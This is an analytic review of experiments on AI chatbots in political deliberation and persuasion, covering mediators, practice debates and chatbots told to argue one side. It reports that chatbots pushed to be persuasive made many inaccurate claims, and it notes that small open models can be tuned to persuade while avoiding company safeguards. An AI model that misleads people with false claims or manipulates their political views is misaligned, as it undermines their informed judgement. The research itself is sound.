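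In a letter to *Science* in May 2025, the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg warned that different voting procedures "can generate very different collective choices from the same inputs" (quoted in mattdpearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?*), and so can different model settings. In the voting-age example, the trial in local elections wins under one rule and comes last under another. According to MINT's summary of the letter, *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they also suspect that people trust the machine because they think it is more objective than it is.

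The 2026 essay presents the voting rule as an advantage because organisers can see and change it, which they can't do with a human mediator's intuitions. They could, for instance, give minorities more weight. But this also lets organisers influence the result, so they should choose and publish the rule before they read any opinions.

Some designers don't try to produce a single statement. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a system that treats dissent as useful information and shows participants the experiences behind different opinions. Its designers want to know whether people who lose a decision accept it more readily when they feel heard. Winning such acceptance is probably a more realistic aim than finding common ground when people's values really conflict.

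## Practice debates with a chatbot

People can also use chatbots to practise arguing about politics, or to avoid arguing with a person at all. Many people avoid political conversations because they expect them to turn hostile, and arguing with a chatbot doesn't put a friendship at risk. Braver Angels, a US citizens' movement, offers its members a "Depolarization Dōjō", where they rehearse difficult conversations with AI characters and get coaching as they go. Brigham Young University's *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Democratic Skills* describes a similar project there.

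*Debate Chatbots to Facilitate Critical Thinking on YouTube* (류, 2024) summarises an early test that Tanprasert and colleagues ran in 2024. Thirty-six people watched YouTube videos that supported their views on tipping or online meetings, then argued with a chatbot that took the other side. A "persuasive" version explained the advantages of its position and showed understanding of the viewer's, while an "eristic" version attacked relentlessly. People reported that both versions made them reconsider their reasoning, but their positions did not change significantly. They mostly examined the persuasive chatbot's arguments, but mostly strengthened their own when they talked to the eristic one. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether they thought any harder than they would have after the video alone.

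### Why argue against yourself?

Two theories suggest that people should practise by playing devil's advocate. *Self-persuasion* is the idea that people who invent arguments for a position can persuade themselves of it. Psychologists expect this to change minds more strongly and for longer than someone else's arguments would, because people think harder about reasons they came up with themselves. The advantage shrinks when the arguments are hard to invent. *Perspective-taking* means working out how a question looks to someone on the other side, which may make that person seem more reasonable even if nobody changes their mind.

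Experiments with classroom debates mostly suggest that students become less polarised when they argue against their own view, and may become more entrenched when they argue for it. If arguing against one's own view also reduced polarisation with a chatbot, anyone could do the exercise at home without finding an opponent.

### Arguing with a chatbot or writing alone

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested this on 527 US Democrats and Republicans. Each person had to argue for or against their own view on a contested question, such as whether everyone should be able to vote by post. 469 people argued with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the other 58 wrote an essay alone. Two weeks later, 350 participants returned to do the same task on a new topic.

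The chatbot played an outspoken acquaintance at a party and always opposed the side the person had to argue. In the "debate" version it kept trying to win, and in the "discussion" version it looked for common ground. Some people were also told that they could earn £1 by changing its mind or showing it a blind spot. Half the conversations lasted more than 16 minutes.

People who argued their own side heard the opposing case from the chatbot. Those who argued the opposite side had to come up with that case themselves, while the chatbot defended what they believed. The experiment therefore compares hearing the other side's arguments with producing them, and the theory of self-persuasion predicts that producing them works better.

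Zhu and colleagues had predicted this too, but found the opposite. Immediately after the first session, affective polarisation had fallen more among people who argued their own side (*d* = 0.21). The study measured polarisation as the gap between how people rated those who agreed with them on the issue and those who disagreed. People who argued their own side also moved further towards the other side's position (*d* = 0.20). Both effects are small, but they are the study's most reliable results because they come from comparing two large groups that both used the chatbot.

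The table compares the chatbot with the essay. "Momentary empathy" is how well people felt they understood the other side's perspective just after the task.

| Outcome | Arguing one's own side | Arguing the opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in affective polarisation | Larger with the chatbot (*d* = 0.33, p = 0.058) | No clear difference (*d* = 0.08, p = 0.681) |
| Movement towards the other side's position | Larger with the chatbot (*d* = 0.43, p = 0.017) | No larger with the chatbot |
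| Momentary empathy | Higher with the chatbot (*d* = 0.74, p < 0.001) | Lower with the chatbot (*d* = 0.53, p = 0.024) |

When the researchers pooled both sides, the chatbot did not beat the essay on affective polarisation or empathy. For empathy, the average combined two large effects in opposite directions. The chatbot apparently helped people who argued their own side and hindered people who argued the other, which a designer who read only the pooled result might miss.

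All the comparisons with the essay are uncertain because only 58 people wrote one, about 29 for each side. The p-value for the drop in empathy implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.07 to 0.99, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. The "no clear difference" in affective polarisation is also compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. Zhu and colleagues deliberately put most people in the chatbot conditions and acknowledge that they had too few essay writers to make strong claims about the benefits of an AI partner. The essay writers also had no partner, so even a clear difference might come from having a conversation rather than from the AI.

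Practice may also have weakened support for democratic norms. Among people who argued their own side, this support fell relative to the essay group (*d* = 0.35, p = 0.024). But 44% of answers before the task were already at the top of the scale, so the measure could detect a decline much more easily than an improvement.

### A later rise in empathy?

People who argued the opposite side with the chatbot gained no general empathy, meaning a lasting tendency to consider other people's perspectives, during either session, but their scores rose in the two weeks between sessions (*d* = 0.17). Zhu and colleagues suggest a *sleeper effect*, in which a message starts to persuade people only after they forget why they discounted it. On this account, the chatbot's fluent defence of their real opinion kept people from taking their own arguments for the opposite side seriously, but they then forgot the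 chatbot's arguments sooner than the ones they had come up with themselves.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers did not plan the analysis in advance, they did not adjust their p-values for the number of tests, and a third of the participants did not return. The corresponding essay group had only ten people. Empathy also did not change significantly between the start and end of the study. A better test would include more essay writers and measure empathy again several weeks later, without a second debate in between.

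### Why the classroom findings did not carry over

Zhu and colleagues think that the quality of the opponent made the difference. In a classroom, students who argue against their own view face another student who defends it, whereas GPT-5.1 can produce a well-informed case for almost any position within seconds. People who played devil's advocate against the chatbot may therefore have come away with better reasons for what they already believed. The chatbot's skill at arguing would also explain why arguing one's own side did not entrench people, since it gave them good reasons to reconsider.

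The results for the two styles fit this explanation. Among people who argued the opposite side, affective polarisation fell more when the chatbot looked for common ground than when it tried to win (*d* = 0.26), and empathy was higher. The style made no significant difference to affective polarisation among people who argued their own side. People arguing the opposite side presumably find it easier to take the arguments they are making seriously when the chatbot argues less competitively.

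Effort probably mattered as well. Students usually prepare for a debate and have classmates watching, whereas these participants were doing a paid online task. About 17% of those told to argue against their own view did not do so. Zhu and colleagues kept them in the analysis, which is right for estimating the effect of the instruction but may understate the effect of devil's advocacy on those who really try it. The £1 offer did not reduce affective polarisation any further, although it slightly increased momentary empathy among people arguing the opposite side.

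The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody debated a person. Zhu and colleagues recommend adding a group that does. It would also be worth testing a chatbot that helps people build the opposing case and never defends their own view, since self-persuasion doesn't, in theory, require an opponent.

### Preparing for a discussion with a person

Practice with a chatbot is most useful if it improves the next conversation with people. The neutral coach that Li and colleagues tested improved later group discussions. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines chatbots that take a position. Each of 83 students discussed with a GPT-3.5 chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. The chatbot either always disagreed with the student, always agreed, or gave one argument for and one against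 whatever the student said.

The students then discussed the same question with "a real person". This was a research assistant who posed as another participant, disagreed using scripted arguments and gradually moved towards consensus. The script made the conversations comparable, but the experiment therefore shows how people talk to someone who always gives way in the end.

| | Opposing chatbot | Reinforcing chatbot | Balanced chatbot |
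|---|---|---|---|
| Changed position during the chatbot conversation | 59% | 33% | 31% |
| Later replies to the person that expressed agreement | 31% | 49% | 39% |
| Later replies that expressed disagreement | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Trust in the chatbot (out of 7) | 4.56 | 5.17 | 5.49 |

The opposing chatbot seems to have changed more minds, but the evidence is weak. Song and colleagues report a significant difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots. Their summary table also lists the difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots as significant, but their text correctly reports that it was not. With the opposing chatbot, 16 of 27 people changed position, compared with 9 of 27 with the reinforcing one, which gives a p-value of about 0.056. A single test across all three groups gives about 0.06. The measure is also noisy, because moving from "agree" to "not sure" counts as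 a change. A third of the people whose chatbot only agreed with them still changed position, so much of the movement may have had little to do with the chatbot's arguments.

These changes also happened before the students met the research assistant. The article's discussion section says they happened during the later conversation, but the researchers did not measure changes during that conversation.

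The difference in agreeable language does come from the later conversation. People who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot used phrases like "I agree" or "You make a good point" more often. Those who had talked to the opposing chatbot gave more non-committal replies, such as "That may be true", but did not disagree much more often. The statistical test treated all 502 replies as independent, although each person wrote about six of them, so it overstates how certain the difference is. It is also hard to say which pattern is better, because agreeing with someone who has just contradicted you can be a sign of listening or just of politeness, and nobody scored the quality of the reasons people gave.

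The trust scores are more worrying. Participants rated whether the chatbot's advice seemed impartial, objective and credible. The chatbot that always disagreed scored low, which is reasonable because it was not impartial. But the reinforcing chatbot was just as one-sided, and participants rated it almost as highly as the balanced one. People who choose their own practice partner may therefore pick one that agrees with them and believe they have heard a fair account.

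### Chatbots that argue for the middle

A practice partner can also be designed to move people towards a particular position. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), that position was the midpoint of a seven-point scale. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes about US support for Ukraine. The midpoint was to keep support at its current level, and Walter excluded anyone who already chose it. One version of the chatbot tried to move people towards the midpoint, and 33% of them moved closer to it, compared with 9% in the control group. Part of the effect remained a month later in a survey disguised as an unrelated study, so people were probably not just trying to please the researcher.

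Walter calls the control chatbot "neutral", but its instructions were to confirm people's opinions and make them more confident. The experiment therefore compares pushing people towards the middle with encouraging them to keep their views. People in the control group hardly changed their views, so the control chatbot probably did not make them much more extreme. It may still have prevented some of them from moderating their views, as they might have done in an open conversation.

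In the second experiment, on immigration, about 280 people talked to a similar chatbot, about 280 talked to a person who could earn $1 by moving them towards the middle, and about 280 read a list of arguments. The three methods did not differ significantly. If anything, the list did best, although people enjoyed the chatbot most and felt that it addressed their concerns better. This matches the experiment on genetically modified food, where a chatbot was no more persuasive than a list. People moved less when the chatbot used more arguments, but this is only a correlation. The chatbot may have kept arguing because someone was hard to persuade.

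Every group in this experiment received arguments, so there is no measure of how far people would have moved towards the middle without them. Some drift is expected when a study excludes everyone who starts in the middle. Someone whose answers vary slightly each time can enter only on a day when they choose a side, and may be back in the middle by the second survey. This could account for some of the overall reduction, which Walter puts at around 10 percentage points.

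The paid persuaders provide a small test of self-persuasion. Their views moved closer to the middle, from 1.87 to 1.75 points away, though the same drift could explain part of this. They also reported understanding the other side less than before and caring about the issue more. Arguing for a compromise to win money may be poor practice in perspective-taking.

Moving people to the middle may not improve political discussion. The midpoint on Ukraine was just the policy at the time, and a moderate opinion can be as badly reasoned as an extreme one. The chatbot also gave people opposite arguments depending on their views. Its instructions included "We don't pay all that much" for those who wanted less aid and "We pay a lot" for those who wanted more. Both claims rest on real figures, and the chatbot had to say that it thought the middle option was best, so it did not have the kind of hidden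 goal that would clearly make this manipulation. But each person got only one side of the case. In the immigration experiment, the list gave both sides' arguments and worked at least as well, which is a good reason to prefer it.

### Changing feelings without changing opinions

Walter's first experiment shifted people's opinions but left them feeling no warmer towards those who disagreed with them. The chatbot's manner may explain why opinions can change without these feelings changing too. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue against 1,035 Americans' most extreme views, and compared them with a chatbot that talked about firefighters. Some of the arguing chatbots were blunt, while others were receptive, meaning that they acknowledged people's points, asked questions and showed that they were listening.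 Both kinds made people's views more moderate by a little under 0.3 standard deviations, but people who talked to a receptive chatbot ended up warmer towards human opponents than those who talked to a blunt one.

At least part of that difference may come from harm done by the blunt chatbot. In the first experiment, a version that acknowledged people's points but did not ask questions left people warmer towards opponents than the blunt version did (*d* = 0.55), but no warmer than the conversation about firefighters did. Zhu and colleagues found no such difference between styles among people who argued their own side. Their debating chatbot may not have been blunt enough to cause offence, because it finished by commenting on the merits of the person's arguments.

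Feelings towards political parties can also change while opinions stay the same. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. They measured affective polarisation as the gap in warmth towards the two parties on a 100-point scale, which averaged 47.5 points at the start. Compared with the gap among people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion, it was 5.3 points smaller among those whose chatbot supported the other party but agreed with them, and 3.1 points smaller among those whose chatbot supported their own party but disagreed with them. People's own positions became neither more nor less extreme.

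The agreeing opponent reduced polarisation mainly by making people warmer towards the other party, while the disagreeing ally did so mainly by making them cooler towards their own. Only the first change is obviously an improvement. There was also no group without a political conversation, so some of the difference might come from the agreeing ally making people more partisan.

The chatbot that disagrees with participants comes closest to a practice debate. Participants wrote their most responsive and detailed messages to it, but its effect on affective polarisation disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. People were also less satisfied with it than with the agreeable ally and less willing to have similar discussions again. This is a problem for any voluntary practice tool, because the people who would benefit most from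 disagreement may be the first to stop using it.

Nearly all the effects had vanished a month later. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may need repeated conversations, but Zhu and colleagues' two-session study offers little support for this. People who argued their own side became slightly more empathetic in the first session, but their empathy did not increase further in the second.

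## Chatbots instructed to change political opinions

Six studies published in 2025 and 2026 measured how far chatbots moved people's opinions when given one side to argue. The chatbots persuaded people in all six. Most of the evidence suggests that they do this by supplying many facts, but it is less clear whether people weigh those facts or are overwhelmed by them.

### Three experiments from 2025

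In May 2024, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration (1,862 Americans) or on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 Americans). It used one of four techniques:

- a single message with general arguments
- a single message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which it gave reasons
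- a six-turn "motivational interview", a method from counselling in which people find their own reasons to change

All four techniques moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. None of the others clearly beat the single general message, although the researchers had expected each technique to work better than the one before it, with the interview working best. The chatbot also increased support for candidates who shared the position it argued for. It had a weaker and less consistent effect on democratic reciprocity (respect for opponents), which had risen in the experiment with the rewording assistant.

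In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,000 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked with a chatbot that supported one of them. David Rand, a senior author, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that the chatbot moved people by "a couple of percentage points". He said this was substantially more than campaign advertisements usually achieve, though not a huge effect. The shifts were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. They were largest among 500 people who discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts, perhaps because most of them had heard far less about psychedelics than about Harris and Trump.

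*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest of the three studies. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues in the UK. The paper reports 76,977 participants, although Simon's figure of more than 42,000 appears to refer to the same experiments. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot that tried to increase their agreement, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although people could stop after two turns and still be paid.

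### What made the chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training and its instructions. The table shows how much each change added to the average shift in opinion, which was usually between 7 and 12 points.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | +3.5 |
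| Picking the most promising of at least 12 possible replies: open models | +2.3 |
| The same method: commercial models | +0.6 |
| Training on transcripts of successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Information about the person | +0.4 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message | +2.9 to +3.6 |

Model size mattered, but less than what developers did to a model after its initial training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both the August 2024 version and GPT-4.5, which is probably several times larger. The researchers also trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's opinion, and used it to choose the chatbot's replies. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive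 as the August 2024 GPT-4o. A group that wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need access to the largest models, and can avoid the safeguards that companies build into them.

Personalisation never added more than one point to the shift in opinion, even though the chatbots knew people's initial opinions and their reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and party. The best of the eight instructions, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions based on psychological techniques, such as appealing to the person's moral values, did worse than the instruction to use facts, and some did worse than the basic instruction.

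The immigration and education experiments don't necessarily contradict the finding that conversations persuade more than single messages, because they could easily have missed the difference. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation. If a single message shifts opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, that gain adds only 1 to 1.6 points, and Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more.

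The result also does not show that interaction itself persuades people. A nine-minute conversation contains much more material than a 200-word message, so people may have changed their opinions more because they read more arguments. This could also explain why chatbots did no better than lists of arguments in the experiments on genetically modified food and immigration. A message as long as the conversation, with the same number of claims, would be a better comparison.

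### More claims, and more false ones

To find out why some versions were more persuasive, the researchers measured *information density*, the number of checkable claims in each conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all versions, and 75% among commercial models.

The changes that produced more claims often made them less accurate. An AI model with web search rated 81% of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Rand suggests that a chatbot makes things up when it runs out of good evidence.

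Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training. Such a chatbot would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed with it. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, whereas the average version made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one.

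False claims may be more a by-product of this approach than a reason it works. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive either. However, that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying persuades people.

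A model can be more persuasive without being less accurate. Among models given the same further training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations made models about 5 points more accurate without making them less persuasive. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy seems to arise mainly when someone pushes a model to make more claims than it can support. Developers could discourage this by penalising false claims during training.

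In the election experiments, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries. According to Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn in a commentary that such differences in accuracy can occur even when models are explicitly told to be truthful, because of imbalances in the models' knowledge.

### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

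Project Debater's speeches had scored below those of human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer systems could beat experts, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, collected between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three of its four experiments, participants discussed a UK policy with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. All the AI persuaders were instructed to provide information, the approach that had worked best in 2025.

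In most groups of human persuaders, the best could win up to £1,000, and many persuaders also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did against the AI. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the policies that everyone would argue about.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
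|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of an online panel | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | Roughly the best tenth of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

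The AI persuaders shifted opinions by about 13 points on average. The table compares the coached debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, which shifted opinions by slightly more than that average. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In separate estimates for each human persuader, nobody reliably beat the AI.

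During coaching, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their average improvement of 1 point could easily be due to chance (95% CI −0.5 to 2.5).

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The difference is large, but giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than changing one's vote.

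### Slowing the AI down

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test whether this advantage in length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that wrote about as much as a debater and waited about 92 seconds before each reply.

The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one and tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). People talked to the two versions of the AI for almost the same number of turns, so longer conversations do not explain the unrestricted version's advantage.

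This is the best evidence on how these chatbots persuade people, because the restriction changed how much and how fast the AI wrote but not the models or their general strategy. The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. If the AI had been persuading people through warmth, we would expect these last two ratings to have fallen most.

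The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Long messages might persuade people because they contain more facts, while fast replies might leave people less time to think of objections. A further experiment could compare an AI that sends long messages slowly with one that sends short messages immediately.

The number of claims also doesn't fully explain the tie. An increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, took the debaters from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and still did no better. The debaters must have had another advantage, such as choosing better claims or explaining them more clearly. The number of claims predicts persuasion very well across all the groups, but skill probably still matters when the AI can't write more than a person.

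Human persuaders also couldn't paste in text or start typing while they waited for a reply. The researchers needed these rules to stop people from using AI-written messages, but staff in a real campaign might not face them and could send prepared paragraphs full of facts. If AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it gives, prepared text might reduce the gap more than coaching did.

### When an instruction to use facts doesn't help

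*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people between August and November 2025. The chatbots argued about whether to raise the US minimum wage to $15 and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper tuition at state colleges.

The first of their two experiments compared chatbots with campaign videos. On tuition, the chatbots increased the share of people who supported the policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video. On the minimum wage, they shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers had to adapt a figure from an earlier experiment. The videos also lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation contained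 more than 600 words from the chatbot. The results suggest that a campaign could gain more from a conversation than from an advertisement if it could get people to have one, but people are far more likely to sit through a short advertisement. (These figures count people who support a policy, so they are not comparable with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.)

Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok 4 the least, with models from OpenAI and Google in between. In the second experiment, the overall effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models almost never refused to argue for the side they were given. Claude refused once and discussed both sides instead.

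The researchers also used the same instruction to provide information that had worked best in the UK. This time it made no difference on average, because it helped some models and harmed others:

| Model in the second experiment | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

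Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, but in the first experiment OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also became less persuasive when given the instruction. Telling a model to use facts therefore does not reliably make it more persuasive.

Chen and colleagues then had an AI model rate the use of ten strategies in 4,790 conversations. Explicit sources and numbers had almost no association with changes of opinion, whereas suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had a strong one. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest an action to someone who already seems convinced, so the suggestion may be a result of persuasion. Strong rebuttals were associated with less persuasion, perhaps because a chatbot has more to rebut when someone keeps objecting.

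These findings count against the idea that more evidence always makes a message more persuasive, but they don't directly contradict the UK results. They are based on ratings of how prominent sources and numbers were, while the UK results are based on counts of factual claims, and a message can contain many claims without naming a source. Counting the claims in these conversations too, especially GPT-5's, would help. If the instruction led GPT-5 to make more claims but made it less persuasive, information density could not be the whole explanation.

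### Political persuasion by phone

An experiment with about 4,300 Americans in May and June 2025, published in *PNAS* in 2026, suggests that AI can change opinions over the phone, even though it can't send 294 words in a second that way. Dolan (2026) explains in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that participants first gave their opinions on government spending on defence and on aid to the poor. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one of these topics to discuss with an AI by phone.

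Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, using one of 14 synthetic voices, held calls of two to three minutes with participants. It asked for each person's view and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. Participants knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI, although the caller didn't repeat this during the call. On average, their opinions moved towards the position the AI argued for, and moved further on defence than on aid to the poor.

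The researchers, led by Ethan Busby, mainly wanted to know why women often have less political influence than men. Human speakers differ in how they argue as well as in their voices, but an AI can follow the same instructions with a male or female voice. The voice made no overall difference to how persuasive the caller was. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary by the research group's laboratory, adds that female voices lost influence when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes, while male voices did not. The reported penalty was small and came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

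At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a three-minute call fits fewer than 500 words from both sides combined. In the contest with the debaters, the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. So a chatbot can have some effect without producing a lot of text, as the restricted AI also showed. It may need a lot of text to beat a skilled person, but the phone experiment can't test this because it had no human callers. If AI loses its advantage in spoken conversation, human canvassers will remain competitive on the phone and at the door.

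### How long the effects last

Some of the change in opinion persists, but most of it fades. In UK experiments published in 2025, people who had talked to GPT-4o kept between 36% and 42% of the original shift one month later. Lin and colleagues also found that the effect remained in many voters after a month.

Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after a longer delay, about ten months for most participants. In September 2026, they contacted people who had taken part in the contests between AI and human persuaders, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This left the AI 1.5 points ahead. A separate group had a new chance to donate to Save the Children after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the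 canvassers had a detectable effect.

A remaining shift of about 2 points is evidence that people were not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. It also suggests that a single conversation matters most shortly before a vote. Repeated conversations might produce a more lasting change, but none of these experiments tested that. Participants were also paid, so the experiments don't show whether people would talk to a political chatbot for this long in ordinary life.

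### Why many facts might persuade people

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations. Each fact may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without considering each one.

The first two explanations describe something close to ordinary learning, in which the content of the arguments matters. If a chatbot argues for more offshore wind farms, a person might be persuaded by its figures on energy prices, jobs and emissions together, or might care only about prices and be persuaded once the chatbot mentions them. Under the third explanation, ten weak arguments could persuade someone as well as ten strong ones.

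If chatbots change opinions by informing people, those who know little about an issue should change their minds more, and some evidence fits this. In the election experiments, voters who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the policy (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). However, people who know little are also less able to recognise a bad argument, so the same pattern would appear if the chatbots were overwhelming them rather than informing them.

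### Good reasoning or too much to check?

These experiments can look like good news for democracy. The chatbots changed minds by giving people evidence, although many researchers had expected people to reject facts that conflicted with their political identity. Tailoring and psychological techniques added little. Ethan Porter, a political scientist quoted by Scientific American, takes this to show that facts can be "the bedrock of successful persuasion". The chatbots' approach also fits Simon's definition of persuasion, since people can inspect the reasons they are given and reject them.

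People may not have been able to inspect the AI's factual claims. A typical conversation in the contest with human persuaders lasted 14 minutes, and the unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims, or one every 23 seconds, including the time people spent writing their own messages. When a persuader made more false claims, people were hardly any more likely to say that it had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). False claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as true ones, and just as strongly associated with people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

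A person in this position is like someone facing an argument graph in which most arguments stand only because nobody has attacked them. If the person answers a few of the 37 claims, the rest go unanswered, and the person may reasonably feel they have lost the argument even if many of the remaining claims are wrong.

People can reason well and still miss a false statistic, because nobody can tell whether an unfamiliar figure is correct just by thinking about it. They have to trust the source, much as they trust newspapers, doctors and teachers, and that trust is reasonable if the source is usually right. A chatbot that is right 62% of the time does not deserve that trust, but a person talking to one can't easily tell it apart from a much more accurate model. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

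Even accurate claims can mislead when they all support one side. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle cites Habermas's ideal that people should follow the "unforced force of the better argument", and points out that this requires reliable information about many positions. A chatbot instructed to persuade provides information about only one. Its messages could get the highest score for justification on the Discourse Quality Index and still tell the reader almost nothing about the other side.

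How long the effects last might help decide between the two readings. Psychologists expect opinion changes to fade faster when people have not thought carefully about the reasons for them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect, so the changes the AI produced did not fade faster. This is only weak support for the more hopeful reading, because the human persuaders' remaining effect was close to zero and so uncertain that the share remaining could be anything from nothing to more than the AI's.

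The result from the slowed-down AI doesn't settle the matter either, because it may have persuaded people less by teaching them fewer facts or by giving them more time to think of objections. A better test would give everyone the same claims and let half the participants take as long as they like, search the web and read the strongest replies from the other side. If their opinions moved about as far as everyone else's, the chatbot's reasons probably persuaded them, but if most of the effect disappeared, it had depended on people not having time to check the claims.

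The evidence so far partly supports each reading. People respond to what the chatbots tell them, and much of it is true, but they can't check it as fast as it arrives. This gives a good deal of power to whoever writes the instructions or trains the model. Small charities could use it to compete with richer opponents, and companies could favour one side of a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. People may have some defence if they know who is behind a chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), Americans discussed economic misconceptions with a chatbot, which was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. But people need some reason to suspect bias, and a chatbot that presents itself as a neutral source of facts may not give them one.

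## An eight-week test of hidden persuasion in everyday chatbot use

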